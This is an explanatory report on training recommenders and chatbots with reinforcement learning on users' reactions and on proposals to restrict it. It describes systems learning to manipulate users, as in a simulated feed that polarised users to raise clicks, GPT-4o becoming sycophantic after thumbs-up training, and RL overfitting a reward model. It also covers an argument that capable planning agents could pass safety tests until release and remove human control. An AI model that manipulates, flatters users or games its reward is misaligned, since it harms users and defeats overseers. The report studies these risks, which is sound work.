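# Restricting reinforcement learning on users' reactions

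## How systems are trained on their users' reactions

Recommender systems choose which videos, songs or posts a person sees next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT write replies to what a person types. Companies train both partly on how people respond, such as whether they click, press "like", keep watching, keep chatting or come back the next day. One training method is reinforcement learning (RL), in which a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward and shifts towards the actions that brought higher rewards. A system can get a reaction by giving people what they want or, at least in principle, by changing what they want, what they believe or how they spend their time. The reward may look the same in both cases. Researchers and companies disagree about whether that possibility justifies limits on the training.

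### One recommender and one chatbot

In *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval*, Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues (2026) trained a recommender for a music feed that plays one track after another. The *state* is the listener's history of tracks and responses. The *action* is the next track. The *reward* is 1 if the listener likes the track, plus 0.1 times the fraction of the track played. A track that the listener likes and plays to the end earns 1.1, while one abandoned halfway without a like earns 0.05. The *policy* is the rule that turns a state into a choice, here a neural network that gives every track in the catalogue a probability. After each track, the program adds the track and the response to the history, then chooses the next track.

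A policy could aim only at the next reward. This one aims at the total over a listening session, in which each later reward counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before:

return = r₀ + 0.9 r₁ + 0.81 r₂ + 0.73 r₃ + …

The *horizon* is the number of future steps that count toward an action's score in training. With a discount factor of 0.9 per track, a like ten tracks from now counts about a third as much as a like now. The learning rule makes each past choice more likely in proportion to the discounted rewards that came after it, so a track the listener half ignored still gets credit if many likes followed.

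An invented example shows how the horizon can change which song training favours. Suppose a familiar song earns 1.1 now and leaves the next ten tracks earning 0.5 each. An unfamiliar song earns 0.1 now but gives the listener a taste for a genre that the catalogue has in bulk, so the next ten tracks earn 0.7 each. Training that counts only the immediate reward, known as myopic training, favours the familiar song. Over the whole session, with each track counting 10% less than the one before, the unfamiliar song earns more, by 4.20 to 4.03, because it changed the listener's taste. Most people would call that good radio programming, but the totals would be the same if the new taste were for something the listener would later regret.

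Most recommenders have been myopic. Matveev and colleagues explain that these systems typically optimise immediate signals such as clicks, because long-horizon RL has sparse feedback, needs heavy infrastructure, and makes it difficult to design rewards and to test a policy before release. The usual mathematical setting for myopic training is the contextual bandit, which assumes that each choice the system makes does not affect the situation in which it makes the next one.

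Companies are now moving towards optimising for longer-term outcomes. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for getting users of Pinterest, an image-sharing service, to return. Return visits come late and are hard to trace to any one recommendation, and only about 4 percent of the occasional users in the paper's data became steady users. The method therefore rewards behaviour within a session that predicts return, such as saving images and following long chains of related ones. Pinterest has deployed it in its home feed, search and notifications.

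However, RL does not necessarily involve a long horizon. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025), from the short-video company Kuaishou, describes an RL stage that scores each video on its own, without counting what happens afterward. A video scores +1 if the user watches it for unusually long compared with videos of similar length in their history. A "dislike" scores −1, and everything else scores zero.

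A system finds better actions through *exploration*, which means trying actions whose reward is still uncertain. A policy that always played its current best guess would never discover the unfamiliar song. Ordinary A/B tests assign users at random to two versions of a product and compare them. Su, Liu and colleagues (2023), working on one of the largest short-video platforms, report in *Long-Term Value of Exploration* that these tests often show exploration as neutral or even bad for engagement and miss its later benefits. Exploration could also lead a system to an action that earns reward by changing people. Training can also use old logs, as with the music recommender, which learned entirely from records of another policy's choices.

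For a chatbot, the state is the conversation so far, the action is the reply and the policy is the language model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the training loop. Engineers give the model a prompt, it writes responses, reward signals rate them, and an update makes higher-rated responses more likely. The signals cover correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers, and their relative weights affect how the model behaves. In April 2025 an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, added a signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The updated model was noticeably more sycophantic, flattering users and validating their doubts and anger. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after release. The company thinks the new signal probably contributed to the sycophancy, along with other changes in the update.

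### Three sources of reward

The reward for a chatbot can come from paid annotators, who compare answers using written guidelines. Engineers then train a reward model to predict the annotators' choices, and that model scores new answers during reinforcement learning.

The reward can instead come from answers that a program can check, such as the solution to a maths problem or code that is run against tests. Latent Space's *[State of Post-Training] From GPT-4.1 to 5.1*, an interview with Josh McGrath of OpenAI, describes the two approaches as the same family of algorithms with different input data, because a maths answer can be verified and a human preference can't.

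The remaining source is users' own reactions. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) list several reactions to chatbots: thumbs up or down, whether the user continues the conversation, the mood of the next message, and whether the user returns the next day. They argue that such signals are worth using because annotators judge by rules that researchers wrote and may not share everyday users' priorities.

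This report covers only training on users' reactions, because only in that case does the person the system influences also supply the reward. When a system is trained to write proofs, a correct proof earns the same reward no matter who asked for it. Training on annotators' ratings is less clear-cut, since the system can influence annotators too. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, point out that an authoritative tone may win an annotator's approval for a wrong answer. But annotators rate an answer and move on, so their later moods and habits are not normally a source of further reward, unlike those of a returning user.

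Companies have good reasons to want this data. It costs little because users produce it by using the product. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (Tahaei, 2026) describes feedback after release as potentially cost-effective, scalable and representative. Few users give explicit ratings; *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of 1 to 3 percent for those who give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. But a product with enough users still yields many ratings. Only about one in a thousand messages from Meta's assistant received a heart reaction, yet Han and colleagues could assemble a training set with a hundred thousand of these reactions.

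User data is also specific to the people a product serves. The coding-tool company Cursor trains its Composer model on the responses of working programmers and can release a new version as often as every five hours. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues write in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, "It's much easier to simulate the computer than the person using it." Cursor is exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations.

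The signals also correlate with income. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a Chinese short-video platform with over 400 million daily users, which earns money from advertisements and from commissions on gifts to live-streamers. Both sources of income depend heavily on how well the recommender maximises time in the app. Kuaishou chose playing time as its reward partly because it moves with time in the app. In an A/B test of the new training on Kuaishou's main app, time in the app rose by 0.23 percent.

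The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* also makes a technical argument for using real reactions. A system in training can learn to exploit a reward model's mistakes, and the report argues that real reactions avoid this problem because they reflect real preferences. That is a fair point about errors in a reward model, but it does not address systems that change users' preferences, since the resulting reactions would still be genuine.

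### User state

User state means the preferences, beliefs, mood, habits and reliance on the system that a person brings to the next interaction. The term can be confusing because "state" in the engineering literature usually means the record in the database. *Large Language Model driven Policy Exploration for Recommender Systems* (2025), for example, represents a user's state by the items the user has interacted with. The music recommender likewise uses tracks, likes and listening times. If the listener is lonely or trying to fall asleep, that affects the training only through its effect on those records.

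*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes users' preferences from the record of their choices. In its model, each user has a hidden internal state, which includes a list of numbers *u* for the user's preferences. An item with features *x* is worth *u*ᵀ*x* to the user, a sum that is high when the features match the preferences. The recommender shows a selection, the user picks an item, and the hidden state then changes depending on what the selection contained. An observer sees only the selections and picks, so they have to assume a rule for how people choose in order to infer preferences.

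More data does not remove the need for such an assumption. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, cite a 2018 proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that behaviour alone cannot reveal both a person's preferences and how rational they are without normative assumptions. The log of someone who watches poker videos until three in the morning could be identical whether they love the videos or are unable to stop. Asking people does not fully solve the problem, because they do not always report their preferences honestly and the wording of a question can sway the answer.

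Finer measurement helps somewhat. Chang and colleagues recorded the mouse movements and webcam-estimated gaze of 59 paid workers as they read chatbot answers. A model given only the text correctly predicted which of two answers a worker preferred 55 percent of the time, barely above chance. Adding the recordings raised its accuracy to 64 percent. This is still inference from behaviour, and a momentary preference between two answers is much easier to check than a habit or a belief.

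Behaviour expresses preferences but also shapes them. Franklin and colleagues stress that people often come to like something after they have chosen it, so a long-time user's click log partly records tastes that earlier recommendations helped to form. Standard engagement measures do not distinguish these tastes from ones the user already had. Carroll and colleagues observe in their 2022 paper that a recommender could completely overwrite a user's preferences and still score well as long as the user stayed engaged.

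### Influence and manipulation

These systems cannot avoid influencing their users. A feed has to show something, and a chatbot that answers a question usually changes what the user believes. Often that change is the purpose of the product. In their 2023 paper, Carroll and colleagues give the example of an RL system that orders maths exercises for students. The system has an incentive to change what students believe, and it would be useless if it did not change their beliefs. A rule against all influence would therefore forbid useful teaching systems as well as manipulative ones.

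Their review of existing definitions finds four criteria by which people mark off manipulation: incentive, intent, covertness and harm.

An *incentive* exists when changing a person's behaviour, beliefs, preferences or psychological state would raise the reward that the system receives in training. One can check for it by drawing a diagram of what affects what. The incentive exists if a path runs from the system's action through the user's state to a reward. The music feed has such a path if the return includes r₁. A long horizon gives the system more opportunity to influence the user, since no system can get a person addicted in a single step. But the incentive can also exist over a short horizon, because a sensational headline can exploit a reader and get a click immediately. Even when the incentive exists, the system may never act on it because it has too little data or too weak a model.

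A system has *intent*, in the sense used here, if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how a behaviour serves its objective, rather than producing the behaviour by accident. The term implies nothing about whether the system has a mind. One possible test is to change how the system's actions affect people and check whether its policy adapts to keep its influence. Researchers have not agreed on how to measure intent.

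*Covertness* is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues call the attempt persuasion when people know about it and agree to it, and coercion when they know about it but don't agree. Many current systems may already meet the covertness criterion, because hardly anyone understands how they work.

Judging whether a recommender harmed its users requires a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. The alternative could be a random feed, a chronological feed, a competitor's app or no app, and each gives a different answer. People who agreed on the baseline would still have to judge which outcome was better. If readers would have drifted to the political left without a news feed, it is not obvious whether a feed that kept their views the same harmed or helped them.

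A training process can meet all four criteria without anyone intending it. The incentive comes from the reward and the horizon, which engineers may have chosen for ordinary reasons. Functional intent can develop if training is strong enough that the policy reliably pursues that incentive. The system is covert if users do not know what it optimises. Harm can follow as a side effect, but a person has to judge that it is harm, and a reward computed from clicks does not include that judgement. An auditor who knows the reward, the data and how users respond could identify the incentive before release. Assessing the other three criteria requires evidence about the trained system and its users.

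### Four views on what to do

Some people would restrict the training, by keeping RL away from user signals or by shortening the horizon, so that a system gains nothing from user tampering (changing a user's state because the change raises its later reward). Others would continue the training and measure its effects, as Meta does with the chatbots in *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), where predictions of user reactions help to rank candidate answers but are not used directly as the RL reward. Others, including Carroll and colleagues in the 2022 paper, would correct the objective by having designers estimate preference shifts before release and penalise those outside a range they trust. Regulators could also leave the training method open and limit what the product does to people, as the draft EU AI Act that Franklin and colleagues discuss did for subliminal techniques that distort behaviour and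 cause harm. People disagree partly about facts, such as how much users change outside simulations and whether chatbots that learn from user feedback learn to manipulate. They also disagree about whether a limit should apply to the algorithm, the signal or the behaviour, and about what evidence would show that the limit had worked.

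## The case for restricting this training

Supporters of restriction argue that a system trained to maximise clicks over a long period can get more of them by changing its users, and that training can produce this behaviour without anyone intending it. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, popularised the argument in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. In *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell* (2023), he told a US Senate subcommittee that recommenders which maximise clicks do so by gradually changing users' behaviour until their choices become more predictable.

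### Russell's argument

In an interview with the World Economic Forum, Russell said that a feed gets the most clicks by sending "a chain of content" that turns the user into someone more likely to click on whatever comes later, rather than by sending what already interests them. The algorithm needs no concept of people to do this, only a click history, perhaps the last hundred or thousand items and the user's response to each. Training adjusts its policy to raise the long-term rate of clicking. Each item changes the user very little, but a heavy user sees hundreds a day.

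Russell adds that people with more extreme views and tastes are probably more predictable. If so, a feed that makes its users predictable would also polarise them, even though its objective contains nothing about politics.

However, the feed is rewarded for clicks, and a user who never clicks is perfectly predictable but produces no reward. A user is valuable if the feed can always find an item they are likely to click, and a person with one consuming interest may fit that description better than a person with many mild ones. The step from clicks to polarisation therefore depends on users with extreme views clicking more on content that matches those views. Russell appeals to common sense only for the link between extreme views and predictability, so this further claim needs its own evidence.

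The evidence for the wider claim is also thin, as Russell acknowledges. The testimony relies on "theoretical analysis and simulations" and cites the 2022 paper by Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, which Russell co-wrote. In the World Economic Forum interview, Russell called the available data suggestive but not conclusive, because social media companies keep the relevant records to themselves. Changing a person is also slow and unreliable, and a feed could gain far less from it than from learning the tastes people already have.

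### Calm and provocative items

A made-up example shows when a feed gets more clicks by changing the user. Suppose the feed can show one of two items at each step. Users click the calm item with probability 0.5, however often they see it. The provocative item starts at 0.4, and each showing raises its probability by 0.1 until it reaches 0.8. The expected clicks add up as follows.

| Steps | Calm item every time | Provocative item every time |
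|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 7.0 |

Training that counts only the next click favours the calm item. The calm and provocative items tie over three steps, and the provocative item leads from the fourth. If later clicks are discounted at 0.9 per step, the rate in the music feed described earlier, the provocative item still leads over ten steps, by 4.31 to 3.26. The calm item would lead only if the discount factor fell below about 0.52.

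The program can benefit from the change in the user without representing it, as long as its records show that people who had already seen several provocative items clicked on more of them. Even here, myopic training does not fully prevent this, because showing the provocative item twice during exploration would raise it to 0.6 and make it the better immediate choice too.

### Strategies that nobody designed

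Real feeds have far more than two items, and engineers might never think of some of the ways a feed can change users. This worry is central to *Unknowable Manipulators* (Albanie, Shakespeare and Gunter, 2017), an early paper on social networks. The paper describes choosing content as an RL problem in which the state includes an estimate of the user's mental state, which the system can only partly observe.

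Albanie and colleagues illustrate this kind of strategy with a bar owner who wants to sell more drinks. The owner can ask customers to buy another or put up pictures of people enjoying themselves, and customers can see what the owner is after. The owner can also hand out heavily salted free snacks, which make customers thirsty without their knowing why. Albanie and colleagues then imagine a network that earns money by advertising energy drinks. A simple algorithm would show the advertisement to a tired student close to exams. A more capable one might show content that keeps the student awake, or disrupt users' sleep over a longer period, because tired people buy more energy drinks.

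They think an algorithm could discover such a thing mostly because of results from games. A program that Google trained to play an Atari boxing game learned to trap its opponent in a corner, which guaranteed a win. But a program can replay a game millions of times under the same rules and get the score at once, whereas the effect of poor sleep on sales would appear late and be mixed up with everything else in a person's life. A large network can partly make up for this by learning from many users in parallel.

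Albanie and colleagues also point to companies that found by trial and error, during the 2016 US presidential election, that targeted fake political stories were extremely effective at winning clicks. This is good evidence that optimising for clicks can reward harmful content. It is much weaker evidence that an algorithm would learn to change users over weeks, because people discovered the tactic and the clicks came immediately.

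If an algorithm did learn such a strategy, its operators might not notice. Albanie and colleagues stress that nobody can easily read a strategy out of a deep neural network, which is part of their reason for limiting what the algorithm can learn from.

### The causal diagram

Later work replaced these illustrations with a method for finding the incentive. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses causal influence diagrams, which have nodes for the system's decisions, its rewards and everything else that matters. An arrow from one node to another means that the first can affect the second.

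Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, build such a diagram for a media feed. They begin with what an engineer would normally write down. The feed's state is a log of recent recommendations and responses. A recommendation affects the next entry in the log, and the reward depends on whether that entry records a click:

recommendation → click → reward

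In one paper's example, two students, Alice and Bob, have clicked on the same three articles about student politics, Alice out of interest and Bob because his friends were in the cover photos. Their logs are identical, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about national politics. A diagram of how users choose articles therefore needs a node for the hidden user state, with an arrow from it to the next click.

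One more arrow completes the diagram. What people read can change their interests, so the recommendation affects the hidden user state at the following step. A second route to reward now exists:

recommendation → hidden user state → later click → reward

A feed trained on clicks can get more of them in two ways. It can show people things they like, as its designers want, or it can turn people into users who click more. Training rewards both because both produce the same kind of click.

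Everitt and colleagues have a name for what the second route creates. A system has an *instrumental control incentive* on some variable X if controlling X would be useful to it as a means to reward. The formal test involves a thought experiment. Keep the system's actual decision, but give X the value it would have had under some other decision *d*. If the expected reward changes, the incentive is present:

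E[reward, with X as it would be under *d*] ≠ E[reward]

A feed has an incentive to influence users' opinions if, under every optimal policy, clicks on today's post would change had the user arrived with the opinions that a different post would have produced. Everitt and colleagues prove that a causal diagram allows such an incentive exactly when it contains a path from the decision through the user's opinions to a reward.

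The diagram also shows why many proposals focus on the horizon. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's version, a recommendation changes the hidden state only in time to affect the next click. Training that ignores everything after the current click therefore cuts the second route and leaves the first intact.

However, a path in the diagram shows only that one thing can affect another, and the actual effect might be zero. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) conclude in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* that a diagram can prove that an instrumental goal is absent, but never that one is present. It also cannot show which of two incentives is stronger. A feed whose users barely change has the same diagram as a feed that could double its users' click rate by radicalising them. The method is therefore better at showing that a restricted design is safe than that an unrestricted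 one is dangerous.

### Two definitions of user tampering

Kasirzadeh and Evans give two definitions of user tampering, because a system may be able to gain from changing its users without ever learning to do so.

User tampering is *learnable* for a recommender if, at some step, it has an instrumental goal to affect the hidden user state. This requires that its recommendations can change the user and that the change would raise its expected reward. The path in the diagram is necessary for this but not sufficient, because whether the change raises expected reward also depends on the specific probabilities and rewards.

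A recommender *exploits* user tampering if, in at least one state, its trained policy makes a different recommendation from the one it would have made after the same training in a world where recommendations don't affect what users later prefer.

In the example with two items, tampering is learnable over ten steps because showing the provocative item repeatedly raises its chance of a click, and the clicks gained later outnumber those lost early on. If users never changed, that chance would stay at 0.4 and training would lead the policy to show the calm item. A policy that shows the provocative item in the real world therefore exploits user tampering. A policy trained on too little data to detect the trend might keep showing the calm item, in which case tampering would be learnable but not exploited.

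The second definition is more useful for judging a particular product, but it is hard to apply. Nobody can retrain a feed on real people whose preferences stay fixed, so an auditor would need a model of the users. The definition is also very strict if read literally, because a difference in one state is enough to count, and two training runs of the same neural network will usually disagree somewhere. Kasirzadeh and Evans saw small variations between runs even in their simple simulation. A practical test would need repeated runs and some threshold for a difference that matters.

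Neither definition mentions harm, so both can also cover the music feed in the earlier example, which earned more by giving a listener a taste for a new genre. Supporters of restriction can reply that a company cannot rely on training to produce only welcome changes.

### Why remedies for reward tampering do not carry over

RL researchers had already worked on a problem that looks similar, called reward tampering, in which a system raises its reward by interfering with the process that produces it, for instance by altering the program that computes the score. Everitt and colleagues propose several designs that remove the incentive to tamper. They also mention Russell's idea that social media algorithms influence users' emotions to get more likes, and suggest that this, if true, would be a present-day case. One might hope that the same designs would protect users.

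Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that most of them cannot. In a feed, the reward function is a fixed piece of code that turns a click into a number, and polarising users does not change that code. The user is part of the environment, so changing the user alters how the environment responds to later recommendations. They therefore classify such changes as "transition tampering".

The remedies depend on this distinction. Work on reward tampering assumes that there is a correct reward function whose hidden settings do not depend on what the system does. The system has only an estimate of those settings, and the danger is that it will corrupt the estimate. A feed has no such fixed target, because its recommendations change the user's hidden state.

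Three of the designs also require uninformativity, which means that the hidden settings at one step must have no effect on the state at the next. A recommender cannot satisfy this condition because its state is a record of clicks, which depend on what the user is like. Engineers could remove all trace of past success from the state, but then the system could not learn which recommendations had worked, and there would be no point in using RL.

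One remaining design, which Everitt and colleagues apply to feeds in *Agent Incentives*, avoids that condition. It trains a separate model of the user's preferences, then rewards the recommender for the clicks that this model predicts instead of the clicks that occur. Changing the user no longer raises the recommender's reward, because the reward depends on the user as they were at the start. The prediction has to leave out the influence of earlier posts, so *Agent Incentives* suggests training the model to predict how many clicks each post would get if the feed showed it on its own.

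Kasirzadeh and Evans accept that this could work in theory but see a serious practical problem. Suppose a user becomes interested in politics for reasons unrelated to the feed. A recommender tied to the old model would keep showing them too little politics. But if engineers update the model from the user's recent clicks, they bring back the path they wanted to remove. A good solution would have to separate changes the feed caused from changes that would have happened anyway. Designers need to make the same distinction to penalise preference shifts.

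### A simulated political feed

Kasirzadeh and Evans then tested whether a standard algorithm would exploit user tampering when it could. They simulated a feed that made 30 recommendations to one user, choosing each time between a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source. A click earned 1 and anything else earned 0, with almost no discounting. There were five types of user, who differed in how likely they were to click on each source at the start:

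| User | Left-wing | Centrist | Right-wing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Moderate left | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Centrist | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Moderate right | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Strong right | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

Users could change in only one way. Each right-wing item a left-wing user saw multiplied their chance of clicking on left-wing items by a random factor that averaged more than 1. Left-wing items affected right-wing users in the same way. The chance could not rise above 0.75, and centrists did not change.

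The algorithm, Q-learning, estimates the total reward that will follow each action in each state and corrects the estimate after each step. Users seldom click an opposing item, but showing one leads to states in which they click matching items more often. Over many episodes, the corrections add the reward from these later clicks to the estimate for showing an opposing item. The algorithm's input was how many items from each source it had shown and how many the user had clicked. It did not include the user's hidden state, but the number of opposing items already shown was a usable substitute.

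Kasirzadeh and Evans ran the trained policy for 10,000 evaluation episodes with each type of user. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of an episode showing mainly centrist and left-wing items, which revealed the user's leaning. It then showed mostly right-wing items in the second quarter and mostly left-wing items in the second half. With right-wing users, it did the reverse. It did not use this strategy on centrist users, who got recommendations close to their original preferences. It did use the strategy on four types of user that the training had not included.

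A rough calculation for the strong-left user shows why this increased total clicks. Showing seven or eight right-wing items in place of left-wing ones loses a little over two clicks. If this raises the user's chance of clicking a left-wing item to its limit of 0.75, the last fifteen items get about eleven clicks instead of six.

The centrist is the most informative case. Kasirzadeh and Evans did not report the comparison that their second definition calls for, with a policy trained entirely on users who cannot change. But the centrist cannot change, and the policy did not show them items they disliked. This suggests that it showed opposing content to the other users because of the effect on later clicks.

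The result depends heavily on the assumption that opposing content polarises people. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this assumption on studies of social media users that found such an effect, and they describe their own version as greatly simplified. The simulation supports the claim that if users react in this way, an ordinary learning algorithm can discover the reaction and use it. It is not evidence that real feeds polarise anyone, because they wrote the effect into the simulated users. If opposing content had softened people's views and made them less keen on their own side's articles, the same algorithm would have learned to avoid it. The simulated users also could not leave. A real person who received a long run of articles they disliked might close the app, which would make the strategy much riskier.

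Kasirzadeh and Evans used the basic form of Q-learning because it provably converges on the best policy, whereas the deep-network version common in industry might have settled on a merely good policy that left users alone. This was a reasonable way to test whether tampering was the best strategy available, but it doesn't show how often a large commercial system would learn to tamper.

Kasirzadeh and Evans also compared the policy with a crude alternative, which recommended at random for the first third of the episode and then kept to whichever source had done best. It earned a similar total reward. They find this worrying, because retraining kept producing the tampering strategy even though a policy that did not aim at tampering could do about as well. The result also supports the case for a restriction, since it suggests that a company might lose little engagement by complying. The comparison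 is imperfect, however, because about a third of the random recommendations would have been opposing items, so the alternative also polarised users somewhat.

### What supporters would forbid

The people who make this argument do not all want the same rule. In his Senate testimony, Russell called for a legal right for researchers to study recommender platforms, arguing that secrecy prevents the experiments that would test the claim. He did not ask for a ban on the training. He also stated a general principle for AI regulation, taken from fields such as aviation and medicines, that a provider should have to show that a product meets safety criteria before selling it. Applied to feeds, that principle would put the burden of proof on the company and could stop some training until the company had met it.

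The narrowest restriction would forbid long-horizon RL on engagement. A company could still use long-horizon RL for other goals, or train on immediate clicks. This restriction follows most directly from Kasirzadeh and Evans, who trace the risk to algorithms that can learn how one recommendation affects the success of later ones, when success means user engagement. They urge "significant caution" in deploying RL on media platforms until there are commercially workable versions that protect users against tampering, but they do not draft a ban.

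They suggest instead a feed that combines several models, each representing a group with an interest in the recommendations, such as users, creators or society at large. Every model except the one for users could be trained with RL. This would keep some of the benefits of planning ahead, but it may not remove the problem. Creators want a growing audience, and an RL model rewarded for audience growth would again depend on users' clicks for its reward.

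As a short-term measure, Albanie and colleagues propose a partial "firewall" that would limit how much information about users' reactions gets back to the system, without restricting the algorithm itself. They do not specify which reactions it should block, and they warn that too strict a firewall would prevent companies from improving their service.

The broadest rule would forbid any RL on user signals, whatever the horizon. Neither paper goes that far. It would cover Kuaishou's method of rewarding each video separately and the thumbs-up signal that OpenAI added to GPT-4o's training, both of which a ban on long horizons would probably miss. The argument for it is that an immediate reaction can also reward a system for exploiting people, as when a user likes a flattering answer. The rule would also be easier to check, since an inspector would only have to establish whether users' reactions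 entered the reward. But it would lose more of the training's benefits than a narrower rule, including those from uses where nobody has identified a way for the system to gain by changing its users.

### The proposed ban on long-term planning agents

A separate proposal is easy to confuse with these because Russell co-wrote it and it would also prohibit some long-horizon RL. In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue that governments should not permit developers to build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents, and should strictly control the resources needed to build them. The paper defines a long-term planning agent as an algorithm designed to produce plans and to prefer those it expects to better serve a given goal over a long period. Michael Cohen said in an interview with the Center for AI Policy that long-horizon RL agents are the central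 example in current research.

A very capable agent that maximises its reward has a strong incentive to remove people's power to interfere if its operators may at some point withhold that reward. Cohen and colleagues connect this potential loss of human control to the risk of human extinction. User tampering requires far less ability. A feed could tamper with its users without any representation of people, and it would fall far below the capability threshold in the proposed ban. The ban would, however, cover a highly capable planning agent whose reward never depended on a user's reaction.

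The two arguments also differ on testing. Cohen told the Center for AI Policy that safety tests would fail for sufficiently advanced agents, because an agent that recognised a test could behave well until its release. Russell thinks large experiments could test the claim about recommenders, but that companies prevent this by refusing to give researchers access.

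## The case for continuing it under measurement

Companies that train on users' reactions can admit that the training sometimes goes wrong and still defend it. Reactions show what people value, including things paid annotators overlook. A company that tests each new version on a random sample of its users can spot a bad one within days and withdraw it. On this view, a restriction would limit useful training to prevent failures that testing already catches.

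The most detailed account of such a process is Meta's paper *CharacterFlywheel*, which follows 15 versions of the language model behind the AI characters that people create and chat with in Meta's apps. The engineers wanted to increase engagement. They could not calculate it directly from a reply, so they built models to estimate it, used those models to train the chatbot, and then tested the result on users.

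### One development cycle

The cycle starts with the millions of conversations that each released version produces. The engineers filter these for privacy and safety, remove near-duplicates and limit any one character to 3 percent of the sample.

Annotators then read a character's description and a conversation and rank alternative replies by how engaging they are. They also flag needless refusals and stock phrases, and rewrite poor replies. Some chat with the characters and mildly provoke them to see whether they stay in role.

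Two kinds of reward model learn from this material. User-signal models learn from production logs to predict a particular reaction, such as whether the user will write again within ten minutes. Preference models learn to predict the annotators' rankings. The main one gives each reply a score *r* and turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(annotator prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

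Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of one point means 73 percent.

The next step is rejection sampling, in which a model writes several replies to each prompt from recent traffic, the reward models score them, and the best one enters the training set if its score is high enough. The new chatbot starts from Llama 3.1, Meta's general-purpose model, and learns to imitate these examples. After a small round of safety and style fixes, the chatbot goes through RL, in which it writes new replies to fixed conversation histories and a reward model scores them.

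The last step is a seven-day A/B test, typically with a tenth of the traffic in each group. *Engagement breadth* is the average share of days on which a user takes part. *Engagement depth* is the average amount of activity, such as messages sent, among users who took part. Depth can therefore fall simply because a better chatbot attracted casual newcomers.

### Where the user signals went

In the process that Meta settled on, the RL reward came from a preference model trained on annotators' judgments and included no user signals. Meta tested five user signals and kept two, the predicted probability that a user would continue the conversation and the predicted probability of a thumbs-up. It used these only to help rank candidate replies in rejection sampling. Elsewhere, *CharacterFlywheel* describes the reward as a composite of preference models and user-signal models, so some earlier versions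 may have used user signals in RL.

The engineers explain why these signals made poor RL rewards. Users save their thumbs-up for the final answer and seldom give one to a clarifying question, so the signal favours long answers over questions. They also tend to give it at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common. The engineers compare this to the sycophancy OpenAI found in ChatGPT. Thumbs-up rates differ between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, which lets a reward model score well by recognising the type of conversation. The reward model can also give too much weight to a user's mood in earlier turns.

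The best-documented case of continuing under measurement therefore follows roughly the rule that the broadest restriction would impose on RL.

Users' reactions still influence the chatbot through the A/B test. The RL stage scores one reply at a time, so it gives no credit for changing the user in a way that increases reward later. A seven-day test does give credit for such a change. If a version leaves people more attached to a character by Wednesday and they come back on Thursday, its breadth rises and Meta has a reason to keep it. The choice between versions then includes the path from the system's action, through the user's state, to a later reward. But choosing among a few versions a year is much weaker optimisation than RL and is less likely to find an elaborate strategy.

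### Results after the public launch

Meta tested eight versions after launching the product in July 2024. In the table, an asterisk marks a change whose 95 percent confidence interval includes zero. The win rate is how often the preference model rated the new version's reply above the old one's, on prompts from the public and Meta's internal testers.

| Version | Breadth | Depth | Win rate, user traffic | Win rate, internal traffic |
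|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.4%* | +3.5%* | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| 9 | +1.7% | +1.4%* | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| 10 | +2.1% | +3.8% | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| 11 | +4.5% | +18.2% | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| 12 | +0.1%* | −2.9% | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| 13 | +2.1% | +19.4% | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| 14 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| 15 | +0.4%* | +5.0% | 55.7% | 50.3% |

Meta reports that seven of the eight versions raised engagement, by up to 8.8 percent in breadth and 19.4 percent in depth. Seven raised breadth and seven raised depth, but only six raised both, and only four of those by a statistically clear margin. Some of the gain came from image generation rather than from training on preferences. Version 9 introduced image generation, which alone raised breadth by 1.7 percent, as much as the whole version did. Images were also the main cause of version 10's gain. The larger gains of versions 11, 13 and 14 are probably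 better evidence that the training worked.

Meta also reports that characters became more obedient to their creators' instructions. Violations, as judged by another language model, fell from 26.6 percent in version 2 to 5.8 percent in version 8. But the rate had already reached 7.5 percent in version 7, the last before the launch, so nearly all of the improvement came before the public could react. The drop is therefore not good evidence that engagement training does not weaken creators' control. The engineers credit annotators, who labelled violations and rewrote the replies.

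### The failure of version 12

Version 12 had the highest preference-model win rate of any version on user traffic, at 70.7 percent. But its win rate on internal traffic was only 43.7 percent, and depth fell by 2.9 percent in the A/B test. The engineers concluded that RL had overfitted to the reward model by pushing the chatbot towards kinds of reply that the model scored unreliably. They then set a ceiling of 65 percent for win rates, with 60 percent as the ideal, and began to treat a large gap between the user and internal rates as a warning.

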